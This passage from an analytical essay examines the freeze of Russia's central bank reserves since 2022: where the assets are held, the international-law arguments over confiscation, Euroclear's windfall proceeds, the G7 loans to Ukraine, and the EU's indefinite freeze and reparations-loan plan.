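Everything except gold and yuan made up 61.4 percent of the reserves at the end of 2021, or about $387 billion, nearly $90 billion more than Siluanov said Russia had lost. Part of the difference may be money that the allies could not or did not block. In June 2021, for example, 5 percent of the assets were claims on international institutions. Outsiders cannot resolve the discrepancy because the central bank stopped publishing the composition of its reserves in March 2022 to limit its exposure to sanctions, as Interfax's *Central Bank to stop disclosing data about reserve structure* (2022) reports.

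Most of the blocked money turned out to be in Belgium, but Belgium does not appear in the Bank of Russia's list of countries for June 2021 because the bank sorted its assets by the home country of the issuer or counterparty. A French government bond held at Euroclear in Belgium therefore counted as French. After China, the largest foreign shares were in France (12.2 percent), Japan (10.0 percent), Germany (9.5 percent) and the United States (6.6 percent).

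The breakdown by custodian is very different. Euroclear held about €180 billion of the slightly more than €200 billion of central bank assets that the EU froze, according to press reports and officials whom Zelikow cites. France held most of the rest, about €23 billion. Outside the EU, he estimates that Japan held about $28 billion and Britain £16 billion, not counting what Euroclear keeps there. The US Treasury reported only $5 billion.

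Zelikow suspects that Russia hid money in Belgium shortly before the invasion. The central bank reported $39 billion in the United States at the end of 2021, and the Treasury found $5 billion two months later, so he infers that Russia withdrew 87 percent of its American holdings in those weeks. He calls this a tentative impression. Some of the money may instead have been in Brussels all along. If the central bank classified its year-end assets as it had those of June, the $39 billion included any American bonds that it kept at Euroclear, which the Treasury may not have counted.

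### Why leaving the dollar gave little protection

The central bank had been preparing for sanctions since 2014, the year Russia annexed Crimea. In its overview of 2021, the Bank of Russia (2022) explains that it planned for two kinds of crisis. In an ordinary financial crisis, such as those of 2008, 2014 and 2020, export prices fall and capital leaves the country, so the bank needs the currencies in which Russian companies trade and borrow, mainly dollars and euros. In a geopolitical crisis, it needs assets that foreign governments cannot block.

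The Bank of Russia therefore bought gold and yuan. Between the end of 2013 and the end of 2021, gold rose from 8.3 to 21.5 percent of its assets and the yuan from zero to 17.1 percent, while the dollar fell from 41.6 to 10.9 percent. But not all the money it moved out of dollars went into safer assets. In 2021, the dollar's share fell by 10.3 percentage points and the euro's rose by 4.7.

Moving reserves from dollars to euros makes sense if the threat comes from the United States alone. If only the United States had blocked its currency, it would have directly reached about 11 percent of Russia's reserves, though it could also have put pressure on foreign banks. Russia had spread its reserves across several currencies, but the governments that issue dollars, euros, pounds, yen and the smaller Western currencies acted together and could reach most of what was not in gold or yuan.

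The central bank could hardly have avoided the freeze by keeping its foreign money at home. In March 2022 it said that non-cash currency always exists in accounts at foreign banks "and therefore can be frozen", Interfax reported. It also admitted that gold and yuan are hard to use quickly in a financial crisis, which is why it had kept so many euros and dollars. In April it was still looking for alternatives, because the few countries whose currencies are easy to trade in large amounts had joined the sanctions, according to Bloomberg Línea's *Russia Has Found No Place Yet to Invest Reserves After Sanctions* (2022).

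Governor Elvira Nabiullina told parliament that month that Russia still had enough gold and yuan, according to the Bank of Russia (2022). Her plan had partly worked, since the allies could have frozen a larger share of the reserves Russia held in 2013. But the reserves meant for a financial crisis and those meant for a geopolitical one could not replace each other. In February 2022 Russia faced both crises at once, and it had lost the reserves meant for the financial one.

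### The rouble's fall and recovery

The official exchange rate went from about 80 roubles to the dollar before the invasion to about 120 on 11 March. The central bank could not sell its dollars and euros, so it tried to make people keep their roubles. On 28 February it raised its key interest rate from 9.5 to 20 percent. Many banks then offered more than 20 percent on three- to six-month deposits.

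Russia also restricted the movement of money. Exporters had to sell 80 percent of their foreign currency earnings, and investors from countries that Russia classed as unfriendly could no longer sell Russian securities. The central bank closed the stock market and limited transfers abroad. Russians withdrew more cash than at the start of the pandemic, and banks borrowed ten trillion roubles from the central bank. Households began to return their money to banks in mid-March, according to the Bank of Russia.

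The American official's prediction that the rouble would go into "free fall" was right for about two weeks, but by early April the currency was back near its level before the invasion. The freeze had blocked Russia's reserves but not its income. Russia went on selling oil and gas, at first for more money than before because prices had risen. *A Proposal for Russian Asset Seizure* (Brookings, 2024), by the economists Joseph Stiglitz and Andrew Kosenko, puts Russia's oil and gas revenue for 2022 at $194.1 billion, almost two-thirds of the sum the allies had frozen. When exporters sold their dollars for roubles under the new rules, they did much of what the central bank would have done with its reserves.

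The sanctions did not end the war. In *Turning Sanctions into Reparations* (January 2023), the American law professor Evan Criddle judged that they had hurt Russia's economy but failed in their main purpose. By then many politicians wanted to use the frozen assets to compensate Ukraine. The G7 later decided that the assets would stay frozen until Russia pays for the damage.

### Whether immunity stops a government as well as a court

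Nobody disputed who could act for the Russian central bank. The allies had no rival board to recognise, as Britain had in Venezuela's case, and no reason to certify other representatives, as the United States had in Afghanistan's. To give the reserves to Ukraine, they would have to take them from an owner whose authority they accepted.

International law protects central bank property more strongly than most other state property. The main text is the 2004 UN Convention on Jurisdictional Immunities of States and Their Property. Under Article 19, courts may not enforce a judgment against a foreign state's property unless the state has agreed to it, has set the property aside for the claim, or uses the property for commercial purposes. Article 21 excludes central bank property from the commercial exception. Ferrari Minesso and colleagues describe the result as near absolute immunity from execution.

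The convention needs 30 ratifications to take effect and did not have them when the freeze began. Russia, Belgium and the United States had not ratified it. Lawyers still cite it as evidence of customary international law, the rules that states follow because they consider themselves legally bound to.

Customary international law also protects states from lawsuits over war damage. In 2012 the International Court of Justice decided that Italian courts could not hear claims against Germany for crimes its forces committed in the Second World War. Germany kept its immunity even though the crimes broke the most fundamental rules of international law. One bill in the US Congress proposed opening American courts to Ukrainian claims against Russia, but Criddle concludes that Congress could not lawfully do so.

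A government can take assets without going to court. Zelikow argues that state immunity protects a state from foreign courts but not from the decisions of foreign governments, and Stiglitz and Kosenko agree. Article 19 of the UN Convention on Jurisdictional Immunities supports this view, since it concerns measures connected with court proceedings. But Zelikow accepts that states must normally respect each other's property, and that Russia could ordinarily claim compensation if they did not. Criddle derives the same rule from the law on expropriation. Confiscation by government order could therefore be unlawful even if it did not violate Russia's immunity, unless Russia's own conduct excuses it.

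### What the law on countermeasures requires

The legal excuse offered is the countermeasure, an otherwise unlawful act that a state takes to press another to stop breaking international law or to repair the harm. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the conditions for countermeasures in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. The articles are not a treaty, but courts and governments widely treat their core as customary law. A countermeasure must respond to a breach, aim to make the offending state meet its obligations, and be proportionate to the injury. It must also be temporary. Under Article 49, a state may suspend performance of an obligation only "for the time being" and should, as far as possible, choose measures that let it resume performance later.

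Ferrari Minesso and colleagues report a broad consensus among lawyers that the freeze meets this standard, citing the international lawyers Ingrid Brunk and Anton Moiseienko, among others. But lawyers are divided over confiscation. Brunk has argued that the doctrine does not cover it. The historian Nicholas Mulder warns of a harmful precedent that could upset the legal and economic order.

Supporters of confiscation start from Russia's debt to Ukraine. In November 2022 the UN General Assembly recognised that Russia must make reparation for the injury it has caused there. By December 2023, reconstruction was conservatively estimated to cost $486 billion, excluding the occupied territories, according to *No more excuses* (Ziskina, Firestone and Nesterchuk, 2024). That is more than all the frozen reserves, so proportionality is the easiest condition to meet. The three lawyers compare confiscation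 to an employer deducting unpaid tax from a worker's salary, which leaves the worker with less money but also a smaller debt. The former US Treasury secretary Lawrence Summers, writing with Zelikow and Robert Zoellick in 2023, also defended a transfer as a fair way to make Russia compensate Ukraine.

The comparison with unpaid tax holds only if an authority has already set the amount owed and ordered its deduction. No court or commission had set the amount Russia owed, and UN General Assembly resolutions of this kind do not bind states. The Security Council could order a deduction, but Russia could veto it.

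This also weakens what Ziskina and colleagues consider their best precedent, the use of frozen Iraqi money to compensate victims of Iraq's 1990 invasion of Kuwait. The United States, Britain and France transferred Iraqi funds to an escrow account without Iraq's consent. But the Security Council had told states to do so in 1992, so they did not have to rely on countermeasures.

Stiglitz and Kosenko also argue from the text of the 2001 articles. Article 50 lists obligations that countermeasures may not affect, such as the ban on using force and the protection of basic human rights, and sovereign immunity is not on the list. Their reading is right, but the omission only means that a countermeasure may affect immunity if it satisfies the other conditions. More broadly, they argue that a government has less to fear from starting a war if it sees an aggressor keep its legal claim to its reserves,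 and that a penalty nobody uses stops deterring anyone. They believe any damage to trust in Western finance happened when the allies froze the assets, a claim that economists dispute.

It is also uncertain who may take countermeasures. The 2001 articles give this right to the injured state, here Ukraine, and leave open what other states may do. Ziskina and colleagues argue that aggression injures every state because it breaches an obligation owed to the whole international community. If this argument fails, it cannot justify the freeze either, since neither Belgium nor the United States was attacked. The many states that joined the freeze have strengthened the case for countermeasures by third countries, but only for reversible measures.

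### Can a taking be temporary?

Once a government has spent confiscated money on Ukrainian power stations, it cannot give the same money back. Supporters of confiscation have tried to reconcile this with Article 49 in several ways.

Ziskina and colleagues argue that the measure would be temporary because states would only suspend their duty to leave Russian property alone for this purpose, and would resume observing it once Russia had made full reparation. This stretches the word "temporary" so far that Article 49 would rule out hardly anything. By the same reasoning, a state could sink a Russian cargo ship and call the measure temporary because it would leave later ships alone.

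A better argument relies on money being replaceable. Suppose Russia owes Ukraine $486 billion and has $300 billion in frozen reserves. If the allies give Ukraine the $300 billion and credit Russia with the payment, Russia has no frozen reserves left and owes $186 billion, so its net position has not changed. If a tribunal or a peace treaty later put the debt at only $200 billion, the allies could refund the other $100 billion.

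The calculation works only if Ukraine accepts the credit and the allies commit to the refund. That commitment would shift the risk that the allies have overestimated Russia's debt from Russia to European and American taxpayers, which governments have been reluctant to accept. Russia also denies owing anything, so from its perspective the transaction is a loss of $300 billion.

Even with a refund, confiscation would still fit poorly with the purpose of a countermeasure, which is to make the offending state act. A freeze gives Russia a reason to pay, because it would then get the assets back. Confiscation takes the payment without any action by Russia and leaves nothing to offer it afterwards. Criddle therefore proposes keeping the assets frozen until Russia agrees to a settlement of claims, however long that takes.

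Zelikow considers this unrealistic, writing that Russia has privately given up on the money and mainly wants to keep it from Ukraine. Ziskina and colleagues add that a freeze which lasts until Russia "voluntarily" pays amounts to a seizure, and that Ukraine has to rebuild now. If they are right about Russia, however, the legal case for a transfer is also weaker, because a state that has given up on its money will not change its behaviour when someone else spends it. The threat of a transfer might still influence Russia, but only until the transfer is made.

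| Condition | Freeze | Confiscation for Ukraine |
|---|---|---|
| Responds to a breach | Yes, the invasion | Yes, the invasion |
| Proportionate | Yes, on current damage estimates | Yes, if the amount counts towards Russia's debt |
| Makes Russia meet its obligations | Russia regains the assets if it pays | Collects payment without Russia's cooperation |
| Lets the normal obligation resume | Yes, when the allies lift it | Only with a credible promise of repayment |

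The words "as far as possible" give supporters of confiscation an argument, because they mean that a state should prefer a reversible measure if one would be effective, not that every effect must be reversible. The freeze is reversible, so the legality of going further depends partly on whether it has failed. It was hard to argue in 2022 that it had, but this becomes easier with each year that Russia refuses to pay. Opponents still have the stronger position under the present rules, because spending the principal without a duty to repay it looks like a final settlement of a debt that nobody has yet determined.

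Zelikow's plan for an international trust comes closer to following the rules than the confiscation he is often thought to support. Russia would remain the owner until the trustees paid its victims, so moving the assets to the trust would be about as reversible as the freeze. He argues that the power to deprive a state of its property and the power to transfer it are the same, and cites a 2024 memorandum by eleven international lawyers in support of transfers. But the trust would only postpone the question of reversibility until the victims were paid. Stiglitz and Kosenko suggest that cautious Europeans could get around this question if governments placed a lien on the assets (a legal claim that secures a debt) and lent Ukraine money against it. The EU later took up the idea of a loan.

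### The REPO Act

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the legal basis for the American freeze, lets the president block foreign assets in an emergency but confiscate them only if the United States is fighting a war or has been attacked. In 2022 Treasury secretary Janet Yellen said that seizing the Russian central bank's assets was not legally permissible in the United States. In the first year of the war in Ukraine, members of Congress introduced nearly a dozen bills on making Russia pay. One of the first would have let the president confiscate sanctioned Russian assets worth more than $2 million, but the American Civil Liberties Union objected that the owners would have no chance to challenge the confiscation in court.

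Congress removed the obstacle for Russian state assets with the Rebuilding Economic Prosperity and Opportunity for Ukrainians Act, or REPO Act, which Biden signed on 24 April 2024 as part of an aid package for Ukraine. It allows the president to "seize, confiscate, transfer, or vest" Russian sovereign assets under American jurisdiction, and directs him to seek a common mechanism with the G7, the EU, Australia and other partners. According to Stiglitz and Kosenko, Congress described Russia's aggression as a unique situation to keep the precedent narrow.

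The Act gives the president authority under American law, but it cannot change what the United States owes Russia under international law, and it may not settle the constitutional question. Before Congress passed it, Criddle concluded that no statute could authorise taking assets without compensation from a country with which the United States was not at war. He cited *Russian Volunteer Fleet v. United States* (1931), in which the Supreme Court required the government to compensate a foreign owner whose property it had taken. That case concerned a company, however, and a foreign state may not have the same constitutional protection.

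The United States has not announced any confiscation of Russian central bank assets under the Act. In November 2026 the U.S. Department of the Treasury still listed the 2022 ban on transactions involving the sanctioned Russian institutions, including transfers of assets to them. One reason for restraint is that the president could take little of the money alone. The $5 billion that the Treasury reported in October 2024 is less than 2 percent of the frozen total. Zelikow has heard of another $5 billion to $6 billion in a classified annex, and thinks the Act also covers dollars that foreign institutions hold for Russia. But most of the reserves were at Euroclear, so any large confiscation needed Belgium and the EU to agree.

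## Taking the proceeds and leaving the principal, 2023 to 2024

By 2023, Euroclear, in Brussels, was earning income on cash that the freeze prevented it from paying out. The EU began to take this income in 2024 without confiscating the principal, and the G7 then lent Ukraine about $50 billion against the income.

### How the blocked cash earned money

Under its usual procedures, Euroclear reinvests the blocked cash at low risk and "does not remunerate cash balances", according to its *Results for the year ending 31 December 2023* (2024). It therefore records the interest as its own income.

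Euroclear adds the interest that issuers pay on unmatured bonds to the Russian central bank's blocked balance, so these proceeds do not include it.

The proceeds were €821 million in 2022, €4.4 billion in 2023 and €6.9 billion in 2024, according to Interfax's *Euroclear's income from frozen Russian assets down 23% in Q1* (2026). They grew because more bonds matured and interest rates rose. The European Central Bank raised the rate it pays on banks' deposits from below zero in mid-2022 to 4 percent in September 2023. In 2023, the Russian cash brought in four-fifths of Euroclear's net interest earnings.

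### The arithmetic for 2024

A few public numbers are enough to roughly reproduce Euroclear's results for 2024. The sanctioned Russian assets on Euroclear Bank's balance sheet grew from €159 billion at the end of March, according to Mondo Visione, to €183 billion at the end of December. The midpoint, €171 billion, is a reasonable estimate of the average balance. The European Central Bank's deposit rate fell from 4 to 3 percent during the year and averaged about 3.73 percent.

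The table compares the results with those in Euroclear's *Results for the year ending 31 December 2024* (2025). From the second row on, the calculation uses the interest Euroclear reported.

| Item | Calculation | Result | Euroclear's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interest | €171bn × 3.73% | €6.4bn | €6.9bn |
| Belgian corporate tax | 25% × (€6.9bn − €0.09bn direct costs) | €1.7bn | €1.7bn |
| Profit after tax | €6.9bn − €0.09bn − €1.7bn | €5.1bn | Not given |
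| Contribution to the EU | €5.1bn × 321/366 × 90% × 99.7% | €4.0bn | €4.0bn |

The interest estimate is €0.5 billion too low, probably because some of the cash is in other currencies. Central bank rates in Britain and the United States were above 5 percent for much of that year. If Zelikow's estimates of the pounds and dollars at Euroclear are right, the higher rates on this money would explain most of the difference.

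The last row contains three adjustments. The EU takes only profits earned from 15 February 2024 onward, which leaves 321 of the year's 366 days. It takes only profits from the central bank's assets, which Zelikow puts at about 90 percent of the Russian total. It takes 99.7 percent of those profits. The close match with Euroclear's figure is partly luck, since the 90 percent is an estimate.

Euroclear kept about €1.1 billion of the profit after tax. This was the income from the first six weeks of the year and from the cash of other sanctioned Russians.

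### From separate accounts to a contribution

EU leaders asked for proposals on using the income in October 2023, and the G7 supported the idea in December. The EU then acted in two steps. The first was *Council Regulation (EU) 2024/576*, which the Council of the European Union adopted on 12 February 2024. It applies to central securities depositories that hold more than €1 million of the Russian central bank's assets.

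From 15 February, these depositories had to account separately for the cash that had built up because of the freeze, and for the revenue it produced. They could still deduct their costs and pay national corporate tax, but they could not distribute the remaining profit to shareholders or anyone else. A depository that needed some of the profit to meet capital requirements could ask its supervisor to release it.

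The regulation also stated that the 2022 ban on managing Russia's reserves did not cover a depository's own reinvestment of the cash, and it applied this rule retroactively from 28 February 2022. Without the rule, someone could have argued that Euroclear had broken the sanctions by investing the money. The proceeds therefore depended on the EU both forbidding Euroclear to pay out the cash and allowing it to invest the cash.

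In the second step, on 21 May 2024, the Council required the depositories to hand over 99.7 percent of their net profits since 15 February. *Council Decision (CFSP) 2024/1471* (2024) requires them to pay twice a year until the freeze ends. EUbusiness reported that a depository may provisionally keep about 10 percent of the contribution to meet capital and risk requirements.

At first, 90 percent of the money went to the European Peace Facility, a fund that pays for military aid. The fund is outside the EU budget because the EU treaties do not allow the ordinary budget to pay for military operations or arms for another country's forces. Member states that had formally abstained from military aid to Ukraine did not have to take part in the arms deliveries. The other 10 percent went to the EU budget, and in 2024 the EU used it for the Ukraine Facility, a programme of loans and grants for Ukraine's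 government and reconstruction.

*The EU's decision to use the profits generated by frozen Russian assets* (Wiśniewska 2024) reports that the depositories kept all profits from before 15 February 2024 to cover the possible legal costs of Russian retaliation. For Euroclear, the income from 2022 and 2023 amounted to just under €4 billion after tax at 25 percent. The EU could have tried to claim this money too, but a retroactive levy would have been easier to challenge and would have left Euroclear with less money to absorb losses in Russia.

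### What the EU and Belgium have collected

Euroclear's income from the Russian assets fell after 2024, even though the assets on its balance sheet kept growing. Euroclear's *Results for the year ending 31 December 2025* (2026) attributes the fall to lower interest rates. Income was about 4 percent of the average balance in 2024 and 2.6 percent in 2025.

| Period | Russian assets at end of period | Interest | Set aside for the EU | Belgian tax |
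|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | €183bn | €6.9bn | €4.0bn | €1.7bn |
| 2025 | €195bn | €5.0bn | €3.3bn | about €1.1bn |
| First half of 2026 | €202bn | €2.3bn | €1.5bn | about €0.5bn |

The tax figures for 2025 and 2026 are estimates, equal to 25 percent of the interest after direct costs. Belga's *Frozen Russian assets at Euroclear pass 200 bn euro mark* puts the tax for the first quarter of 2026 at €270 million, which is consistent with the estimate. Belgium also collected €1.085 billion for 2023, before the EU took anything. Belgium taxes the income first, and the EU's 99.7 percent applies to what is left.

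Euroclear paid the EU about €1.55 billion in July 2024 and was due to pay about €2 billion in March 2025. It paid another €1.6 billion in July 2025. According to Euroclear, by July 2026 it had paid about €6.6 billion in total and expected to pay €1.4 billion more that month. The payments are smaller than the amounts set aside because Euroclear provisionally keeps its 10 percent.

The company's costs from the sanctions and Russia's response to them have also risen. Direct costs were €94 million in 2024, €113 million in 2025 and €146 million in the first half of 2026. In 2025 the company also made a provision of €342 million for risks.

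The fall in Euroclear's interest income may have ended in 2026. Income was 23 percent lower than a year earlier in the first quarter, but only 13 percent lower over the first half. Мамаев (2026), in *Euroclear в 2026 году получил 3,6 млрд евро процентных доходов*, gives €3.6 billion for the first nine months, down 6 percent. If that figure is right, the third quarter brought in about €1.3 billion, probably a little more than in the third quarter of 2025. Мамаев also puts the payments to the EU since 2024 at about €8 billion.

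Forecasts from May 2024 differed widely. The European Commission's *Commission welcomes Council decision on the use of proceeds* predicted €2.5 billion to €3 billion a year for Ukraine. MNI's *Council Approves Use Of Russian Windfall Profits For Ukraine* (2024) quoted a Reuters report that the EU expected €15 billion to €20 billion in profits by 2027. Euroclear's contributions have matched or exceeded the lower forecast. It had set aside €8.8 billion by mid-2026. At €3 billion a year, the total would reach about €13 billion by the end of 2027.

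### Did the proceeds ever belong to Russia?

The Council of the European Union based its case on Euroclear's terms. Under the applicable rules, the depositories would not have to give the income to the Russian central bank even after the freeze ended. The Council concluded that the income was not a sovereign asset and that the rules protecting such assets did not apply to it. It also argued that the depositories had no good claim to keep the money, because they could not expect to profit unduly from sanctions.

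This reasoning explains why the rules cover only depositories. Other financial institutions may owe the owner of a blocked deposit interest on it, and that interest would be Russian property. The Council treated depositories differently because their clients normally withdraw cash within a day and earn nothing on it.

Russian officials have called the contribution theft, and the central bank's lawsuit in Moscow claims lost profits as well as the frozen assets. If the bank had been free to act, it would have bought new bonds when the old ones matured, as it had done for years, rather than leave its money in an account without interest. The Commission concedes part of this point when it writes that the revenues "only accrue because of decision to immobilise these assets".

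The result can be arbitrary for the owner. Suppose the Russian central bank had two French bonds of €1 billion each, both paying 3 percent a year, that differed only in maturity date. One matured in March 2022 and the other will mature in 2032. In the four years to March 2026, the second bond added €120 million in interest to the bank's blocked balance. The first added no interest, although Euroclear was investing the repaid cash throughout. The EU treats the €120 million as Russia's and the income from investing the cash as Euroclear's.

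A balance without interest also loses purchasing power, so leaving the principal untouched preserves the number of euros Russia could recover but not their real value. At 2 percent inflation, €200 billion loses about €4 billion of its real value in a year, more than the EU collected from Euroclear in 2025.

The EU can reply that the contribution took nothing from Russia. In 2022 the freeze stopped the central bank from investing its money, and Euroclear's terms gave the income to Euroclear. Without the contribution, the profit would have belonged to Euroclear and eventually to its shareholders. At the end of 2023 these included a Belgian state investment company with 12.92 percent and the French state-owned Caisse des Dépôts with 10.91 percent.

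This reply is convincing on title. The Russian central bank had no contractual right to the income, so the EU did not need the legal theories that supporters of confiscation use for the principal. Zelikow's description of the measure as an expropriation of Euroclear is more accurate legally than Russia's claim of theft. The Council answered that objection by noting that the depositories could deduct their costs and did not have to bear an excessive burden.

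But title does not settle whether Russia is owed compensation. If the freeze is a lawful countermeasure, the lost income is one of the costs Russia bears until it meets its obligations. If a tribunal found the freeze unlawful, Russia could seek compensation for what its money would have earned, whatever Euroclear's contract provides. By then, the EU would have spent the income on weapons and loans. The case for taking the proceeds therefore still depends partly on whether the freeze is lawful, although it is much stronger than the case for taking the principal.

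### The $50 billion in loans

A contribution of about €3 billion a year was small compared with Ukraine's needs. The United States proposed giving Ukraine many years of income at once through loans to be repaid from future proceeds. G7 leaders agreed to the loans, called Extraordinary Revenue Acceleration, at a summit in Italy in June 2024 and settled the details in October.

| Lender | Amount | Approximate value in dollars |
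|---|---|---|
| United States | $20bn | $20bn |
| EU | €18.1bn | $20bn |
| Canada | C$5bn | $3.7bn |
| United Kingdom | £2.26bn | $3bn |
| Japan | ¥472bn | $3bn |

The EU had authorised a larger loan, of up to €35 billion, according to the European Parliament's *Establishing the Ukraine Loan Cooperation Mechanism* (2024). That amount would have let it lend most of the money itself if the United States had not taken part. The United States transferred its $20 billion to a World Bank fund for Ukraine in December 2024, a month before Donald Trump returned to office.

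Ukraine is formally the borrower, but the lenders do not expect it to repay the loans from its own budget. Euroclear pays its contribution from the proceeds to the EU, which set up the Ukraine Loan Cooperation Mechanism to pass the money to Ukraine as grants. Ukraine uses these grants to repay the lenders. The Commission must first confirm that a loan from another country is eligible and then approve Ukraine's requests for payment, according to EU Monitor's *Annexes to COM(2024)426* (2024).

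To fund these repayments, the EU changed how it divides the contribution. For profits made from 2025 onwards, 95 percent of it goes to the mechanism and 5 percent to the European Peace Facility. Most of the income that had paid for weapons now repays loans, although Britain's loan, for one, is for military spending.

The loans will take a long time to repay. If they total €45 billion at 3 percent interest, and the mechanism receives €3 billion a year, €1.35 billion of the first year's receipts would go on interest and €1.65 billion would reduce the debt. At €3 billion a year, repayment would take about 20 years.

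Repaying the loans would take longer if interest rates were lower. If Euroclear earned only 1 percent on €204 billion, its income would be about €2 billion a year. After Belgian tax, and counting only the central bank's 90 percent share, about €1.4 billion would reach the EU. That would barely cover the interest in the example, so the debt would hardly shrink. Higher rates would speed up repayment, provided the interest on the loans did not rise with them.

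The plan also depends on the freeze lasting for most of that time. If the EU released the assets, Euroclear would pay the cash to the Russian central bank and the proceeds would stop. The mechanism can accept money from governments and other sources, but nobody has promised enough to replace the proceeds. The EU raised its share by selling bonds guaranteed by its own budget, so it would have to repay its bondholders even if Ukraine could not pay. The other lenders would have to collect from Ukraine or accept losses.

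The G7 answered that the assets would stay frozen until Russia paid for the damage it had caused. Ukraine could then repay the loans from the reparations. But a peace agreement might release the assets without full reparations, and the lenders would lose their source of repayment. The loans therefore gave each lender a financial reason to oppose an early release.

In 2024, the lenders could not be sure that the freeze would last even a year, because EU governments had to renew it unanimously every six months. Before committing its money, the United States asked the EU for a longer renewal period. Hungary blocked the change, so any one member state could still end the freeze and the income that was supposed to repay the loans.

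## The EU's indefinite freeze and the failed reparations loan, 2025 to 2026

Until December 2025, the EU's freeze depended on a unanimous vote every six months. That month, the EU adopted a second ban that needs no renewal. The European Commission also proposed lending the blocked cash to Ukraine, but the plan failed the same month, mainly because governments disagreed about who would pay if Russia recovered its money early.

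### One vote could have released the assets

Hungary had threatened to block renewals. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) says the EU introduced the new ban because it feared such a veto. In October 2025 EU leaders had promised to keep the assets frozen until Russia ended the war and paid for the damage, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Costa on ban on transfer of Russian assets* (2025).

An American peace plan made a veto more tempting in November 2025. The United States reportedly wrote the 28-point first draft with considerable Russian input. According to *Article 122 TFEU* (Kreilinger, 2025), the draft would put some of the frozen assets into "US-led efforts to rebuild and invest in Ukraine", with the United States receiving half the profits, and some into a separate American-Russian investment vehicle. Europe would contribute another $100 billion to reconstruction.

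Little of the central bank's money was in the United States, so the plan depended mostly on assets in Belgium. One sympathetic EU government could have released those assets by refusing to renew the freeze.

### What Regulation 2025/2600 forbids

The Commission published its proposals on 3 December, and the Council of the European Union adopted *Council Regulation (EU) 2025/2600* (2025) nine days later. The regulation prohibits any direct or indirect transfer of assets or reserves belonging to the Russian central bank or to anyone acting for it, such as the National Wealth Fund. It contains no exceptions, whereas the 2022 ban allowed them when strictly necessary for financial stability.

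Institutions that hold the assets must manage the matching cash separately. They also had to tell the Commission how much they hold, where and in which currency by March 2026, and must report this every three months after that. Governments had published little of this information, and the regulation does not oblige the Commission to publish it.

While the ban lasts, nobody in the EU may pay a Russian claim that arises from it or enforce a judgment that Russia obtains over it. The central bank can still ask a court to review whether the ban is lawful. It has challenged the regulation before the EU's General Court, according to Global Sanctions' *Russian Central Bank begins EU Court challenge to regulation freezing its assets* (2026).

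The ban ends only when Russia has stopped its war, has paid enough reparations for Ukraine to rebuild without economic or financial harm to the EU, and no longer poses a serious risk to the EU's economy. A ceasefire would therefore not end the ban. A peace treaty like the American draft would not end it either, unless the Council of the EU, where national ministers vote, changed the regulation.

The text is not entirely clear about who decides whether Russia has met the conditions. Under one paragraph, the ban "shall cease to apply" once they are met, which suggests that it would end automatically. Under the next, the Council amends the regulation on a proposal from the Commission and sets rules for winding the ban down. Kreilinger takes this to mean that the Council must vote. In practice, Euroclear would be unlikely to pay out some €200 billion on its own judgement that Russia had "objectively"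 ceased to be a risk.

A vote of this kind needs a qualified majority, which means at least 15 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65 percent of the EU's population. The Commission must review the ban every year, first by 31 December 2026, but the ban continues if no action follows the review.

| | Sanctions since 2022 | Regulation 2025/2600 |
|---|---|---|
| Area of policy | Foreign and security policy | Economic policy |
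| Vote needed to adopt | Unanimity | Qualified majority |
| If governments do nothing | The freeze expires within six months | The freeze continues |
| Who can end it | Any one government, by refusing renewal | The Commission and a qualified majority together |

### Economic policy or foreign policy

The EU avoided the unanimity required for sanctions by adopting the new ban under Article 122 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets the Council take "measures appropriate to the economic situation" on a proposal from the Commission. The European Parliament has no vote. The Council had used the article during the euro crisis, the migration crisis and the pandemic, and after 2022 mostly to deal with the war's effects on energy supplies. It had never used the article for sanctions, according to Til Leichsenring and Julia Popp in Verfassungsblog's *From Security to Economics*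 (2025).

The governments voted in writing. Hungary and Slovakia voted against the regulation, and Viktor Orbán, the Hungarian prime minister, called it "unlawful". Belgium voted in favour but reportedly joined Italy, Bulgaria and Malta in stating that the decision should not become a precedent for avoiding unanimity in foreign policy.

To use Article 122, the Council of the European Union had to explain how a ban on paying the Russian central bank protects the EU's economy. It began with the damage the war had already done:

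- In the median member state, annual growth in 2022 and 2023 was 1.9 percentage points lower than the Commission had forecast.
- Governments spent more than €365 billion from 2022 to 2024 to soften the effect of high energy prices.
- Supporting people who had fled Ukraine may have cost them more than €155 billion by 2025.

The Council then argued that Russia's budget was so strained that any money it recovered would go directly to the war. Russia could pay for more sabotage, cyberattacks and drone flights in the EU. It could also fight for longer, and European governments would have to spend more on Ukraine and on their own defence.

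Leichsenring and Popp consider support for Ukraine politically justified, but they deny that these effects turn an asset freeze into economic policy. EU courts decide which legal basis a measure needs by looking at its main purpose. Article 40 of the Treaty on European Union also forbids the EU to use its other powers to bypass foreign policy procedures. The new ban is almost identical to the one in the sanctions, and the Commission proposed it as part of a package to finance Ukraine. Leichsenring and Popp conclude that its real purpose was to prevent a Hungarian or Slovak veto.

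In a comment on their article, Bruno Immanuel Striebel objected that the EU's top court had not yet interpreted Article 40 in its current form and had sometimes let the EU pursue foreign policy aims under other powers. Leichsenring replied that this was possible only if foreign policy was not the main aim. He also pointed out that all the Council's earlier measures under Article 122 in response to the war had time limits.

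The critics have the better argument about purpose. Taking money from a hostile state nearly always reduces the harm it can do, so under the Council's reasoning almost any sanction would count as economic policy. The Council's best defence is scale, since few sanctions keep about €200 billion from a government fighting a war on the EU's border.

Leichsenring and Popp think that a Russian lawsuit is very unlikely to overturn the regulation, but that a suit by an outvoted government, such as Hungary's, could overturn it. Even then, the central bank would not immediately recover its money, because the regulation left the older sanctions in place. The freeze would again depend on unanimous renewal of those sanctions.

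### How the reparations loan would have worked

The indefinite freeze was meant to prepare for a much larger step, a loan to Ukraine. A September 2025 proposal would have lent Ukraine about €140 billion of the cash at Euroclear. The Commission's version of 3 December allowed up to €210 billion over four years, about the value of all the Russian central bank assets frozen in the EU. *Ukraine Reparations Loan* (2025), a legal analysis on the website of the Kyiv School of Economics, explains the plan in detail and defends it.

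Of the roughly €193 billion that Euroclear held for the central bank, about €176 billion was by then cash. If the EU had used €100 billion of it, the loan would have worked as follows:

1. An EU regulation obliges Euroclear to invest the €100 billion in debt securities issued by the Commission. Euroclear hands over the cash and records the securities in its place. For accounting purposes, the securities count as equivalent to cash.
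2. The Commission lends the €100 billion to Ukraine in instalments and without interest. Ukraine can spend it on its budget and on weapons.
3. Euroclear still owes the Russian central bank €100 billion, and the bank still cannot withdraw it.
4. If Russia pays reparations, Ukraine uses them to repay the Commission. The Commission redeems the securities, and Euroclear can pay the central bank once the EU lifts the freeze.

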